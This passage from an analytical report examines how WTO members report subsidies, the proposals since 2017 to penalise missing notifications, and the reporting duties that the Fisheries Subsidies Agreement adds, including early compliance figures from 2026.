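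Comparisons like these could be routine if the notifications were easy to search. The Secretariat's spreadsheet of the 2021 round was a start, but Xiang and colleagues say the WTO soon dropped the project because certain members, whom they do not name, opposed it.

### Who can investigate another government

All the counter-notifications described above came from the US, which has unusual means of finding foreign subsidies. The USTR compiled the 2011 lists with the Department of Commerce, which runs US duty investigations. By the end of 2016, the department had 37 countervailing-duty orders in force on Chinese products. A separate interagency unit helped with later counter-notifications and looked for unreported subsidies in Russia and Southeast Asia.

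Even so, the US, the best-informed member, could not share everything it knew. It left numerous Chinese subsidies off the 2011 list because they were unique to particular companies and it had learned of them from confidential business information supplied during duty investigations. These subsidies included grants, loans made for policy reasons, and land and raw materials at low prices. Other governments would find this kind of support the hardest to discover for themselves.

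Smaller governments can still question and challenge other members' subsidies. Australia asked half the questions in the 2024 review and won the only notification ruling described here. Guatemala joined both the famous-brands challenge and the sugar case, each time alongside larger complainants that could share the legal and investigative work. Sugar is also one of Guatemala's own exports. A small country without such allies, or without an exporter that has noticed lost sales, is much less likely to look for unreported subsidies.

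The review also depends heavily on which governments choose to take part. Australia and the UK submitted 24 of the 28 sets of questions in October 2024. Other agendas list questions from New Zealand, Türkiye and Chinese Taipei (the name Taiwan uses at the WTO), so interest is a little wider than that one meeting suggests. But if one or two trade ministries moved their staff to other work, most of the questions could stop, and no other government would have to take over.

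### Whether exposure changed later reports

India's history makes it harder to credit China's improvement to the 2011 counter-notification alone. Earlier that year, India had sent its first notifications since 2001. They covered 2003 to 2009 and described only three programmes, all export subsidies run by the central government, according to the WTO's *Request from the United States to India* (2011). The US responded on 6 October by listing 50 more. It also counter-notified China that day, on a larger scale.

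China has filed every two years since 2018 and reports local subsidies. A decade after the challenge, India had still not notified any sugar subsidies to the SCM Committee, and after fifteen years it was still catching up on old rounds. One counter-notification was evidently not enough to change what India reported.

The pressure on China lasted much longer. The 2011 counter-notification was the 42nd document in the WTO's series of questions and replies about China, and by October 2024 the series had 134 documents. The US also sent more counter-notifications and kept imposing duties, while the EU asked China to report its local programmes. China had its own reasons to improve its reporting, including a wish to answer the charge that it ignored WTO rules, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the pressure.

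The EU's request about local subsidies is the clearest case in which a challenge changed the reports. The EU asked for the whole category, and China included it in every later filing. The United States asked about particular measures, many of which had already ended, and China apparently never reported most of them. Asking for a category may work better because the government can agree without admitting that it hid any particular subsidy. One example is weak evidence for this, and the subsidies China added were small by Chinese standards.

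## Proposals to penalise missing notifications

Counter-notification works only when another government has looked for the subsidy. Since 2017, several governments have proposed penalising the failure to notify itself. The US wanted members that were late to lose some of their WTO privileges. The EU wanted dispute panels to presume that an unreported subsidy does harm. In 2020 the US, the EU and Japan suggested banning an unreported subsidy if the government responsible would not supply the facts when challenged. WTO members have adopted none of these proposals.

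### Penalties that grow with the delay

The US presented its first plan in October 2017 and hoped that ministers would adopt it at their conference in Buenos Aires that December. More than a dozen developed and developing members criticised it in the Council for Trade in Goods, many of them for being punitive (Raja, 2017, *US transparency proposal criticised at WTO Goods Council*). Ministers did not reach consensus on it. The US tried again on 1 November 2018, this time with Argentina, Costa Rica, the EU and Japan. Australia and Chinese Taipei joined soon afterwards.

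*Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO* (Kwa and Lunenborg, 2019) reprints the 2018 text, which covers most of the WTO's agreements on goods. A member that missed a deadline would first explain the delay and send whatever it had ready. The penalties would begin if it still had not sent a complete notification after a year.

| Time since the deadline | Penalties |
|---|---|
| One to two years | Its representatives cannot chair WTO bodies. Other governments need not answer its questions when the WTO reviews their trade policies. It pays a supplement on its WTO contribution, provisionally 5 per cent. Its record gets special mention in reports to the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences. |
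| Over two years | All of the above. The WTO also labels it an "Inactive Member", and it speaks after every other member in formal meetings. |

The penalties would end once the member filed its missing notifications. A member could avoid them by asking the Secretariat for help and cooperating with it. Developing countries could also avoid them by listing the notifications they lacked the capacity to prepare and the help they needed.

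The sponsors borrowed the idea from the WTO's rules for members that fall behind on their contributions, but made it harsher. Those rules impose no surcharge, do not make members speak last, and make a member inactive only after three years. Kwa and Lunenborg also pointed out that a member three years behind on its contributions loses access to most WTO training and technical assistance, so it might be unable to get the help it needs to avoid the new penalties.

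In April 2026, 80 members, nearly half the WTO, had still not submitted their subsidy notifications for the 2021 round. The proposed penalties would have labelled each of them inactive unless it had asked for help. A label shared by so many governments would carry little stigma, and few would lose much by speaking last when so many others did too.

The text also left open who would decide whether a notification was "complete". Kwa and Lunenborg point to the subsidy notification of March 2018 in which the US, the proposal's main sponsor, answered the question about trade effects by saying that they were difficult to determine. On a strict reading of "complete", the US could have faced penalties for that answer.

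### Presuming that an unreported subsidy does harm

The EU's July 2017 proposal would shift the burden of proof in some subsidy disputes. A government that challenges a generally lawful kind of subsidy can win by proving that it caused "serious prejudice", for example by taking sales from the complainant's exporters or pushing down prices. Raja (2017), in *US reiterates it will not engage in negotiations on trade remedies*, describes two versions of the proposal. In the broader version, a panel would presume serious prejudice from any subsidy that the government had not notified. In the narrower one, it would do so only if another member had asked the government to notify the subsidy, got no result and taken the matter to the SCM Committee. In both, the subsidising government could still win by proving that its subsidy had not caused the harm.

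The European Commission's concept paper *WTO modernisation* (2018) mentioned a milder possibility, in which a panel would presume only that the measure was a subsidy. That presumption would have helped Australia in the sugar dispute, where India denied that its measures were subsidies.

The EU argued that the presumption would strengthen the incentive to comply without changing the duty to report. But *Reversing the Burden for Non-Notified Subsidies* (2018), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, pointed out that it is hard to prove a subsidy has no adverse effects. A complainant needs to show harm in one market, while the subsidising government might have to rule it out in every market the complainant named, using sales data that belong to foreign companies. The post nevertheless concluded that the change could do a lot to encourage notification.

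The presumption in the broader version would treat poor administration as if it were concealment. Suppose a small state gives its only fish cannery a modest, lawful grant and does not report it because the one official who handles WTO matters has left. If a larger exporter brought a dispute, the panel would presume that the grant had harmed the exporter, and the small state would have to pay economists to show that it had not. If it could not afford them, it would lose a case it might have won had the official stayed.

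Failure to notify is also poor evidence of harm, because the members that most often fail to report have the least effect on world trade. Hoda found that 22 of 35 least-developed members had filed no subsidy notification for any of the four rounds from 2015 to 2021. A lapsed clause of the SCM Agreement presumed serious prejudice based on the kind of subsidy a government gave, whereas the EU's proposed presumption would depend on whether the government had notified the subsidy.

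The European Commission wanted to reserve sanctions for governments that engage in "systematic obfuscation", rather than those that lack capacity. Yet in the same paper it described the presumption without any exception for weak administrations.

Some rich countries opposed the presumption, as did some poorer ones. Canada, China and Switzerland all thought it went too far (Freedman 2017, *EU faces WTO pushback against subsidy-crackdown plan*). At a meeting that October, Norway was unconvinced and Russia objected to shifting the burden of proof. China said that governments failed to notify mainly because they lacked capacity, and that the change would upset the balance of rights in the Agreement. South Korea feared a sharp rise in countervailing duties. The US welcomed the EU's "bold ideas", and Australia, Japan and Singapore were willing to keep talking, as Raja reported.

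### Banning a subsidy when the government will not explain it

On 14 January 2020 the trade ministers of the US, the EU and Japan agreed on a tougher approach in outline. According to the USTR's *Joint Statement of the Trilateral Meeting of the Trade Ministers* (2020), they wanted to amend Article 25 so that a subsidy would become prohibited if three things happened:

- the government had not notified it;
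- another member had counter-notified it;
- the government then failed to supply the required information in writing within a set time.

A complainant does not have to prove that a prohibited subsidy caused harm, and a government that loses the case must withdraw the subsidy. The ban is therefore more severe than the EU's presumption, which a government can rebut. But it applies to fewer cases, because the government gets a warning and a chance to answer. The small state with the cannery could keep its grant by sending the details in time.

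The ministers also wanted to reverse the burden of proof for some especially harmful subsidies, such as very large ones and those that keep uncompetitive firms in business. The subsidising government would have to show both that the subsidy had no serious negative effects on trade or capacity and that there was "effective transparency" about it. This would give governments a reason to be open about the subsidies that pose the greatest risk to competitors, without adding the same burden for less harmful ones.

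The ban still depends on other members to find the subsidy, which few can do. It also lets a government leave a subsidy unreported for years and avoid any penalty by answering in time once another member finds it.

### Objections about capacity and double standards

In July 2019 the African Group, Cuba, India and Oman, which opposed penalties, set out their position in *An Inclusive Approach to Transparency and Notification Requirements in the WTO*. They argued that a country's ability to report depends on its level of development, and that the WTO should adjust the duties accordingly. They proposed simpler forms, longer deadlines and more technical help, though they did not expect help alone to solve the problem. They rejected punitive measures and any transparency duty beyond the existing ones. They also wanted anyone proposing stronger duties to provide evidence that the remedy fitted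 developing countries' actual difficulties.

This last demand was reasonable. The sponsors of the 2018 text had good figures on how many notifications were missing but little evidence on why, and the remedy depends on the reasons. Hoda, a former deputy director-general of the WTO, recalls a member in the late 1990s that had two officials in Geneva and two in its capital to deal with all the international organisations based in Geneva. A fine would not have given it more staff. This argument against fines is much weaker for India, which has a large civil service.

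The group also accused rich members of a double standard. It said that some take two years or more to send farm subsidy notifications due within 120 days, and that many fail to report changes in their rules on services. According to Kwa and Lunenborg, the US notified two such changes in services rules between 1995 and early 2018, while Albania notified 122 and China 58. They add that the 2018 text gave members two years to submit farm notifications, which suited the US because it was usually at least two years behind with its own.

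Kanth reported that South Africa's ambassador, Xolelwa Mlumbi-Peter, told the General Council that developed countries "must lead by example". The US failure to report on services weakens its standing to propose fines, but it does not show that the fines would fail. Nor does it make up for missing information about other countries' subsidies, such as a provincial bank's loans to a steelmaker.

Parts of the counter-proposal have little to do with subsidies. The group wanted rich countries to do more to transfer technology to the poorest ones. It also complained that WTO meetings overlap, that informal talks are not minuted and that small groups take decisions in private. It suggested that members report every year how many patent applications draw on traditional knowledge, which would be a new notification duty, although the group otherwise rejected new ones for developing countries.

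The group would allow counter-notification, in which one member reports on another's measures, only where an existing agreement provides for it. The SCM Agreement does, so this restriction would not affect counter-notification of subsidies.

### How the sponsors answered

The sponsors responded mainly by changing the text. They dropped the financial penalty in an early revision, added a transition period of several years and offered help to all members, according to GRACES's *Les membres de l'OMC examinent une proposition révisée visant des réformes*. The ninth revision removed the remaining punitive measures, Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO members praise revamped U.S. transparency proposal* reported. By May 2022 the number of sponsors had grown to 24, including Colombia, Paraguay and the Philippines, and India welcomed the changes, according to the Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India*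 (2022).

Hoda found that by the twelfth revision the sponsors had also stopped encouraging wider use of counter-notification, and that a proposed working group would look at simpler forms. Two disputes remained. The sponsors still wanted the WTO's reviews of each member's trade policy to cover its record on notifications, which made developing countries suspicious. India and China wanted the working group to deal with services and intellectual property as well as goods, but the sponsors offered only to consider this later.

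The US ambassador, María Pagán, pleaded with members to read the revised text closely and see that it added no new obligations, according to Inside U.S. Trade. India replied that the text created a false "us vs. them" narrative. By then the two sides disagreed more about each other's motives than about the text. Hoda thinks proposing penalties at all was a mistake that may have delayed agreement by a few years.

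The European Commission answered the argument about capacity more directly, saying that plenty of help was already available and that preparing a notification can show a government whether its own policies are consistent. It still wanted sanctions for wilful and repeated failures, but never explained who would decide that a failure was wilful.

### Whose behaviour the proposals would change

The invented figures from the earlier model roughly show how each proposal would work. The small state has no subsidies. Filing a report that says so costs it $10,000, and staying silent costs it $2,000. The large state has a contested subsidy that others know little about. A full report costs it $32 million, staying silent costs $10 million, and a report that leaves out the subsidy costs $3 million.

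Suppose the two states pay the WTO $30,000 and $20 million a year. Over a two-year budget, a 5 per cent supplement would cost the small state $3,000 and the large one $2 million. Not reporting would then cost the small state $5,000 in total, still less than reporting would. It would choose to report if keeping the right to chair committees and not having to speak last were worth more than another $5,000 to it, which is quite possible. Its easiest option would be to ask the Secretariat for help, and it would report if that help made reporting cheap enough.

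The large state would avoid the 2018 penalties by filing on time and leaving the subsidy out. Even if someone judged its report incomplete and fined it, the omission would cost it $5 million, compared with $32 million for a full report. The other penalties would have to amount to more than $27 million to make a full report the better choice. WTO members may decide for themselves whether they are developing countries, so the state could also call itself one and claim to lack capacity.

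The EU's broader presumption would instead make hiding a subsidy riskier. In the model, a large state that hides its subsidy has a 5 per cent chance of losing a $1 billion case. If the presumption raised that chance to 10 per cent, leaving the subsidy out would cost $53 million, and a full report would be cheaper. The two options cost the same at 7.9 per cent, so a fairly small increase could be enough. But the presumption helps only a complainant that already knows about the subsidy, so the risk would barely rise for a subsidy that nobody was likely to find.

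| Proposal | Small state, no subsidies | Large state, contested subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 penalties | Asks for help, and may then report | Reports on time but leaves the subsidy out |
| EU presumption, broader version | No change | Reports the subsidy if others are likely to find it |
| EU presumption, narrower version | No change | Waits until another member asks, then reports it |
| 2020 ban | No change | Waits until another member counter-notifies, then supplies the information |

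The penalties would therefore mainly affect governments whose reports matter least to competitors. The presumption and the ban would put pressure on governments with subsidies to hide, but would not reduce the large number of members that fail to notify.

An easier remedy for the small state already exists elsewhere in the WTO. Hoda explains that a member with no anti-dumping law can say so once and need not report again until that changes. A similar rule for subsidies would let the small state pay its $10,000 once instead of every two years. The members that still didn't report would then be more likely to have subsidies, so a missing report would be stronger evidence of them. Hoda instead proposes that the poorest and smallest members report perhaps once every five years, or only when the WTO reviews their trade policies.

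### The reform talks of 2025 and 2026

A new penalty would need the consent of the governments that might face it, because the General Council takes such decisions by consensus. The EU, the UK and the US argue that treating consensus as unanimity is an abuse, according to the South Centre's *MC14 Mapping of WTO Reform Submissions* (2026), while India regards consensus as fundamental to the WTO.

The Council for Trade in Goods meanwhile made smaller changes that involved no penalties. In July 2025 it added a standing agenda item for reports on how members had resolved trade concerns (Kaushik, 2025, *As US tariffs pinch, WTO bats for transparency through additional notification obligations*). That November it considered 13 reports from its subsidiary bodies on making notifications better and more punctual (Bahamas Trade Info, 2025, *Members welcome progress on trade concerns, how to improve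 notifications*).

The Secretariat also follows up on late notifications in some fields. The WTO's *Secretariat outreach work on overdue transparency notifications and broken links* (2025) describes how it does this for trade facilitation, which concerns customs procedures. Staff monitor overdue notifications and check submitted ones for dead web links. One notification had 87. They send the government a marked-up copy, and the government returns a corrected one. Like the Secretariat's work on tariffs, this kind of help would be less useful for subsidy reports.

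Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. On the second day, India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, warned against using transparency rules to justify retaliation or challenge legitimate domestic policies, according to Madhyamam's *India warns WTO against misuse of transparency norms in trade disputes*. The conference ended without an overall declaration. Its chair said "we ran out of time", according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

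According to SEATINI Uganda's *African CSOs Reflections on MC14* (2026), ministers adopted only two decisions, one on small economies and the other on special treatment for developing countries under the rules on product standards and food safety. Neither dealt with missing notifications. Ministers sent a draft declaration and work plan on WTO reform back to Geneva, and the chair recommended that the General Council adopt them in May, according to the WTO (2026). A work plan would give members a timetable for further talks, but would not itself penalise a late report.

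The most concrete change came in November 2026, when the Goods Council agreed to the yearly analysis of submission rates and timeliness described earlier (WTO news report, *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns*). In 2018, the European Commission had asked for more, including deadlines for answering other members' questions and permission for the Secretariat to assess the quality of notifications. Members still have no fixed deadline for answers or new subsidy form.

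## The extra reports required by the Fisheries Subsidies Agreement

The Fisheries Subsidies Agreement, which WTO ministers adopted in June 2022 and which took effect on 15 September 2025, bans three kinds of fishing subsidy and adds to what members must report about fishing subsidies in general. Ordinary subsidy notifications seldom show which boats get the money or whether the fish they catch are running out. The new agreement adds both to the reports, but its wording lets governments leave them out.

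### What members reported before the agreement

Governments spend about $35.4 billion a year on fishing subsidies, according to a 2019 estimate by Rashid Sumaila and colleagues at the University of British Columbia. About $22 billion of that helps fleets catch more, including $7 billion for cheap fuel. *The WTO's 'Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies' will mark its first anniversary* (Gresser, 2026) breaks the estimate down by country.

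The subsidies that members have notified are much harder to add up. Until 2021 the information was scattered across members' separate notifications. That year IISD collected every notified subsidy for catching wild fish at sea in one document, the *Compilation of WTO Notifications on Fisheries Subsidies* (2021), so that negotiators could find the information.

Part of any gap between the $35.4 billion and a total taken from that document would come from differences in definition, as with steel and aluminium. The university's estimate includes money that governments spend on managing and studying fish stocks, much of which is not a subsidy to any company. It also includes what governments pay one another for access to fishing grounds, which is not a subsidy under the new agreement.

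The number of governments reporting is better known. Wolfe cited a count showing that only 13 members made any fish-related notifications in 2015. In December 2017, ministers failed to agree on fishing subsidies and instead promised to carry out their existing reporting duty under Article 25.3 of the SCM Agreement, according to the text published by the Third World Network. Atieno reported that, at a later SCM Committee meeting, the US said 17 of the 26 biggest providers of fishing subsidies had notified, some for the first time in 20 years. Canada thought the situation was better than two years earlier.

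The ministers' promise may have helped, but it created no new duty or penalty. The negotiations probably mattered more, because several members said they could not bargain over programmes they knew nothing about. Nine of the 26 still had not reported.

A UN Environment paper from before the 2017 conference, *Options for improving the transparency of fisheries subsidies*, suggested that members should supply data on the fishery as well as the subsidy. Article 8 of the new agreement takes up this idea.

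### Article 8, clause by clause

The British government printed the treaty text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023). The agreement covers only subsidies that are specific under the SCM Agreement, and only fishing at sea. It bans subsidies:

- to vessels or operators found to have engaged in illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing;
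- for fishing overfished stocks;
- for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages.

Those regional bodies, called regional fisheries management organisations, are groups of governments that set fishing rules for species, such as tuna, that are found in several countries' waters or on the high seas. Article 8 sets out what members must report.

| Clause | What the member reports | Is it binding? | When |
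|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1(a) | The kind of fishing activity each subsidy supports | Yes | In its regular subsidy notification |
| 8.1(b) | Stock status, conservation measures, fleet capacity, names and numbers of the vessels that benefit, catch | Only "to the extent possible" | In its regular subsidy notification |
| 8.2 | Vessels and operators it has found to have engaged in IUU fishing | Yes | Every year |
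| 8.3 | Measures that put the agreement into effect, including the bans | Yes | Within one year, then whenever they change |
| 8.4 | Its fisheries regime, with the relevant laws | Yes | Within one year, then whenever it changes |
| 8.6 | The regional bodies it belongs to, with their rules, stocks and blacklists | Yes | When the agreement takes effect |

The details required by Article 8.1 go to the SCM Committee as an addition to the standard form. Under members' practice of notifying every two years, the next notifications are due on 30 June 2027. The other reports go to a new Committee on Fisheries Subsidies, which must examine them at least every two years.

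The binding items are mostly laws, lists and documents that a government already has. A member can meet the duties in Articles 8.4 and 8.6 by sending a link to an official web page and keeping the link up to date. The optional items would show what a subsidy does. In a legal commentary, Mazzotti (2022) criticised the agreement for requiring the most significant data only "to the extent possible". Mazzotti accepted that the phrase addresses a legitimate concern, since many developing countries lack the staff to report, but thought it too vague.

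The agreement deals with the concern about staff separately, by allowing some members to supply the extra details every four years. This applies to least-developed members and to developing members with no more than 0.8 per cent of the world's marine catch, which is roughly 640,000 tonnes of a total of about 80 million. The concern therefore does not fully justify the phrase "to the extent possible", which also covers all other members, including Japan and Norway.

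The number of boats is a better argument for the phrase. The world has about 3.7 million motorised fishing vessels, according to FAO figures cited by Gresser, and no ministry could list every small boat that bought subsidised diesel. But only 191,000 vessels are longer than 24 metres, and large boats receive about $28 billion of the $35.4 billion in subsidies. Members could have required vessel names only for large boats and still covered most of the money.

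A government must explain why it leaves out an item in Article 25, but it doesn't have to explain why it leaves out an optional one. Other members therefore cannot tell whether a ministry lacks catch data or would rather not publish it.

Article 8.8 adds that Article 8 does not require members to provide confidential information. It does not define "confidential" or specify who decides what qualifies. A tax office that treats each company's refunds as secret could rely on this clause to withhold the names of the vessels that received them.

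The yearly list under Article 8.2 is compulsory, but it contains only vessels that the member itself has found to have broken the rules. Under a footnote to Article 3, members don't have to open investigations. A country that never inspects its trawlers can therefore truthfully send an empty list, and better policing makes the list longer.

Other governments can fill some of these gaps. If a coastal state finds that a foreign vessel has fished illegally in its waters, it must notify the committee. The government that subsidises the vessel must then stop the subsidies and report the measures it has taken. Regional fisheries bodies also keep blacklists, which their members must send to the committee. Some of the evidence therefore comes from governments with an interest in exposing the offender. Under the SCM Agreement, by contrast, a rival government may report a hidden subsidy but is not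 required to.

Members can question one another's reports much as they do under the SCM Agreement, again with no deadline for answers. A member that thinks a report is missing can also start a dispute, but it would have to use the WTO's ordinary process, because the faster procedure for prohibited subsidies covers only breaches of the three bans.

### A fuel subsidy on both forms

Suppose a coastal state refunds the fuel tax that its 200 trawlers pay. The refund is 20 US cents a litre and the fleet burns 100 million litres a year, so the scheme costs $20 million a year. No other industry gets the refund, which makes it a specific subsidy. The trawlers catch 50,000 tonnes of mackerel, which is plentiful, and 30,000 tonnes of hake, which the government's scientists consider overfished. A neighbouring state has found one of the trawlers fishing illegally in its waters.

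| Item | What a full report would contain | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| **SCM form** | | |
| Title, period, purpose and legal basis | Fuel tax refund, 2025–26; to keep the trawler fleet in business; a finance act | Yes |
| Form and recipients | Tax refund, paid to trawler owners on proof of purchase | Yes |
| Amount | 20 cents a litre; $20 million a year | Yes |
| Duration | No end date | Yes |
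| Trade effects | Figures on fish production, consumption, imports and exports | Yes, but each member chooses the statistics |
| **Added by Article 8** | | |
| Kind of fishing | Trawling for hake and mackerel | Yes |
| Stock status | Hake overfished, mackerel not; both shared with the neighbour | To the extent possible |
| Conservation measures | Catch limits; no hake fishing for two months a year | To the extent possible |
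| Fleet capacity | 200 trawlers, with their total tonnage and engine power | To the extent possible |
| Vessels that benefit | 200 names and identification numbers | To the extent possible |
| Catch | 30,000 tonnes of hake, 50,000 tonnes of mackerel | To the extent possible |

A foreign competitor can learn from the SCM form how much cheaper the fuel is, but not whether the refund is lawful. The one compulsory addition, the kind of fishing, isn't enough to tell either. If the government also fills in the optional items, the competitor can work out that the refund is worth $100,000 a year to the average trawler and $250 for each tonne of fish. It can also see that the refund supports fishing for an overfished stock. If the $20 million is divided by weight of catch, $7.5 million goes to hake.

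Reporting a stock's status is therefore risky for the government. A stock counts as overfished under the agreement if either the coastal state whose waters are being fished or the relevant regional body recognises it as overfished. Another member could argue that writing "overfished" in the report amounts to that recognition, and that the ban therefore applies. Article 8.7 repeats the protection that Article 25.7 of the SCM Agreement gives to notified measures, but does not extend it to what a government reports about its fish stocks.

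The entry on conservation measures has the opposite effect, because a government may subsidise fishing for an overfished stock if the subsidy, or some other measure, is meant to rebuild the stock to a sustainable level. Reporting the two-month closure might therefore help the government defend its subsidy. Governments will probably find it "possible" to describe their conservation measures more often than the state of their fish stocks. Members will be able to check this once the 2027 notifications arrive.

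If a neighbouring country catches a trawler fishing illegally in its waters, the trawler's own government may not subsidise it for at least as long as the neighbour's penalty lasts. If the government's report lists the subsidised vessels, the neighbour can check whether the trawler is still among them. Otherwise, the neighbour has to ask, or guess from the fact that the scheme covers all trawlers.

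For two years after the agreement took effect, other members cannot bring a case against a developing country over its subsidies to IUU fishing or overfished stocks within its own waters. The next subsidy notification is due in June 2027, and the exemption ends eleven weeks later, on 15 September. Other members could then challenge the subsidies that the country had just reported.

The government could avoid both forms by extending the refund to every business that burns diesel. The refund would then probably not be specific, so neither agreement would cover it, even though the trawlers would still receive $20 million.

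Even a specific fuel subsidy is lawful if it breaks none of the three bans, for example when it helps boats fish legally for a healthy stock. FISHBIO's *What the WTO's Deal to Curb Fisheries Subsidies Means* therefore describes fuel subsidies, the most common harmful kind, as largely unaffected by the agreement. India's fisheries ministry likewise said in October 2026 that subsidies for fuel, gear, ice and boatbuilding belong to a second phase of talks, according to IANS's *India's WTO fisheries ratification a pragmatic step* (2026).

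### The first reports

Members had to report on their regional bodies when the agreement took effect in September 2025, and their one-year reports were due by September 2026 (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026).

| Date | Notifications received | Members that had filed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | – | 12 |
| August 2026 | 33 | 21 |
| 29 October 2026 | 78 | 28 |

The May figure comes from *Members adopt rules of procedure at first Fisheries Subsidies Committee meeting*, a WTO news report, and covers reports on regional bodies. Those reports were more than seven months late by then, although a member can meet the requirement by providing a web link. Members had some excuse, since the committee had never met before and decided only at that meeting how they should submit documents electronically.

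Gresser gives the August figure, and the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026) gives the latest one. The one-year deadline of 15 September fell between these two counts, so between 21 and 28 members had filed something by then.

By late October about 124 members had joined the agreement. The WTO counts the EU as a single filer in these figures, so subtracting its 27 member states leaves 97 possible filers. Twenty-eight of them, or 29 per cent, had sent at least one report. Some members joined during the year and may have later deadlines. Excluding them would raise the share to a third at most.

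On the same basis, about a third of members had sent their 2025 subsidy notifications after sixteen months. Except for those on regional bodies, the fisheries reports were only six weeks overdue, so compliance with the new agreement may still turn out better. But the agreement required documents that were easier to prepare, and only from governments that had recently chosen to join. The count also doesn't distinguish between members that sent one of the four reports and members that sent all four.

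The deadline seems to have had some effect. More than half the notifications arrived between August and the end of October, though only seven of the members sending them had not sent one before. Most governments that had sent nothing by August had still sent nothing by the end of October.

At its October meeting the committee reviewed 34 notifications from 20 members:

- Seventeen members had reported on their regional bodies. They included China, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the US.
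- Eleven had sent lists of vessels and operators found to have engaged in IUU fishing. China, Canada, Chile and the UK were among them, but the EU, Japan, South Korea and the US were not.
- Three had described both their fisheries regimes and the measures they had taken to apply the agreement. They were Albania, Costa Rica and Switzerland.

The 34 are probably roughly the ones that had arrived by August, so they are little evidence of who met the September deadline. The remaining 44 may include one-year reports from larger fishing nations. Still, it is odd that landlocked Switzerland had described its fisheries laws before the committee looked at a description from any of the world's ten largest fishing countries.

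Much of what the committee reviewed was already public. Regional bodies publish their own rules and blacklists, and governments that belong to the same body each submit much the same information. The treaty allows them to report jointly, which would save work. The reports on fisheries laws are more useful, because a foreign official would otherwise have to find the relevant acts and read them in the original language.

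None of the 34 described a subsidy. Members are supposed to report those details in their notifications to the SCM Committee, and the latest round was due eleven weeks before the agreement took effect. The part of Article 8 that deals with money will therefore remain untested until 2027. Descriptions of the agreement sometimes overstate what governments have promised. Gresser, for instance, writes that members must identify the vessels that receive subsidies, but doesn't mention that they need to do so only as far as possible.

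The committee was still considering draft templates in October, so the first members to file had no agreed template. Their reports may be as hard to compare as the subsidy notifications that Secretariat staff had to sort by hand.

Poorer members can get more help with these reports than with ordinary subsidy notifications. The agreement set up the Fish Fund, to which members contribute voluntarily. By October 2026 the fund had approved 43 grants worth about $5.1 million, an average of nearly $120,000, for 41 developing and least-developed members. In July it approved grants for 17 of them, partly to improve reporting procedures and data collection, according to allAfrica's *WTO Fish Fund to Support Nigeria, Others in Implementing Agreement* (2026).

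With such help, Tonga's officials prepared a notification at a workshop in Nuku'alofa from 20 to 22 May 2026 and submitted it on 3 June (Freight News, *Fish Fund supports first notification under the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, 2026). Filing so soon after the workshop is strong evidence that a lack of staff was the main obstacle there. But the WTO lists Tonga only among the members that reported on their regional bodies, which is about the simplest report in the agreement. Cataloguing subsidies and matching them to fish stocks would take much longer than the three-day workshop.

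### Fishing nations outside the agreement

Article 8 binds only members that have accepted the agreement. In November 2026, 42 members, which accounted for almost 20 per cent of the world's sea catch, had not accepted it, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026). They include Indonesia, the second-biggest fishing nation and the only one of the top ten that has not accepted it.

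India also did not join until 20 July 2026, when it deposited its acceptance, according to Odisha Diary's *India Becomes a Party to the WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2026). Mexico, Morocco and Thailand had still not joined in April 2026, according to Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026).

The missing countries matter less by money spent than by fish caught:

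| Government | Estimated fishing subsidies a year | In the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| China | $7.5 billion | Yes |
| European Union | $3.8 billion | Yes |
| United States | $3.4 billion | Yes |
| South Korea | $3.2 billion | Yes |
| Japan | $2.9 billion | Yes |
| Russia | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Thailand | $1.1 billion | Not in April 2026 |
| Indonesia | $0.9 billion | No |
| All others | $11.1 billion | Some |

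The six large subsidisers that have joined spend $22.3 billion, or 63 per cent of the estimated world total. Indonesia and Thailand together spend less than 6 per cent. These estimates date from 2019, so Russia's predates its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but only a large change would put Indonesia and Thailand ahead of the six.

Indonesia must still notify its fishing subsidies under the SCM Agreement, but it does not have to name the kind of fishing they support, list offenders or describe its fisheries laws. However, a neighbour that has joined the Fisheries Subsidies Agreement can list Indonesian boats in its own reports if it catches them fishing illegally in its waters.

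The reporting duties may also be short-lived. The agreement ends in September 2029 unless members first agree on further limits, chiefly on subsidies that lead to overcapacity and overfishing. Talks on these limits have been deadlocked, and members plan to resume them in 2027. Indonesia argues that the proposed limits violate the UN Law of the Sea.

If the talks fail, members will have had to include the fishing details in only two rounds of subsidy notifications, in 2027 and 2029. A small-catch member that reports every four years might supply the details only once. Its fisheries ministry would have little reason to build a system for recording which boats receive subsidies when the duty may lapse two years later.

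### Checking the reports against outside data

Fishing leaves more evidence outside government files than a low-interest loan does. Biologists can survey a fish stock, and anyone with internet access can track many large vessels. This makes some parts of a report easy to check, but not the subsidy itself.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gathers much of the world's fisheries data and gained permanent observer status in the new committee in May 2026. FAO (2026) offered its expertise in data, stock assessment and fisheries monitoring. It estimates that 37.6 per cent of the world's marine stocks were overfished in 2023, up from 10 per cent in the mid-1970s, so other members would have good reason to ask for evidence if a member described all its subsidised fisheries as healthy.

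An FAO assessment cannot trigger the ban on subsidies for fishing overfished stocks. Only the coastal state or the relevant regional body can recognise a stock as overfished for that purpose, using the best scientific evidence available to it. If FAO scientists thought a country's hake was overfished and its government did not, the government could go on subsidising the trawlers. Other members could use the assessment to embarrass the government, or argue in a dispute that it had ignored the best evidence.

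Checking a notification's catch figures against the FAO's database is a weaker test than it seems, because the FAO compiles its statistics largely from what governments send it. A match may show only that a government gave the WTO and the FAO the same figures. The FAO's statistics also determine which developing countries fall below the 0.8 per cent limit and may report every four years. A developing country that under-reported its catch could therefore qualify to report less often.

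Vessel tracking is more independent. Large ships carry transponders that broadcast their identity and position, mainly to prevent collisions, and websites publish the signals. In September 2026, Gresser looked up the *Vladivostok 2000* on one of these sites, which showed it in the Bering Sea. The Russian-flagged ship is 228 metres long and is thought to be the world's largest fishing vessel. It has been on a blacklist for IUU fishing since 2014.

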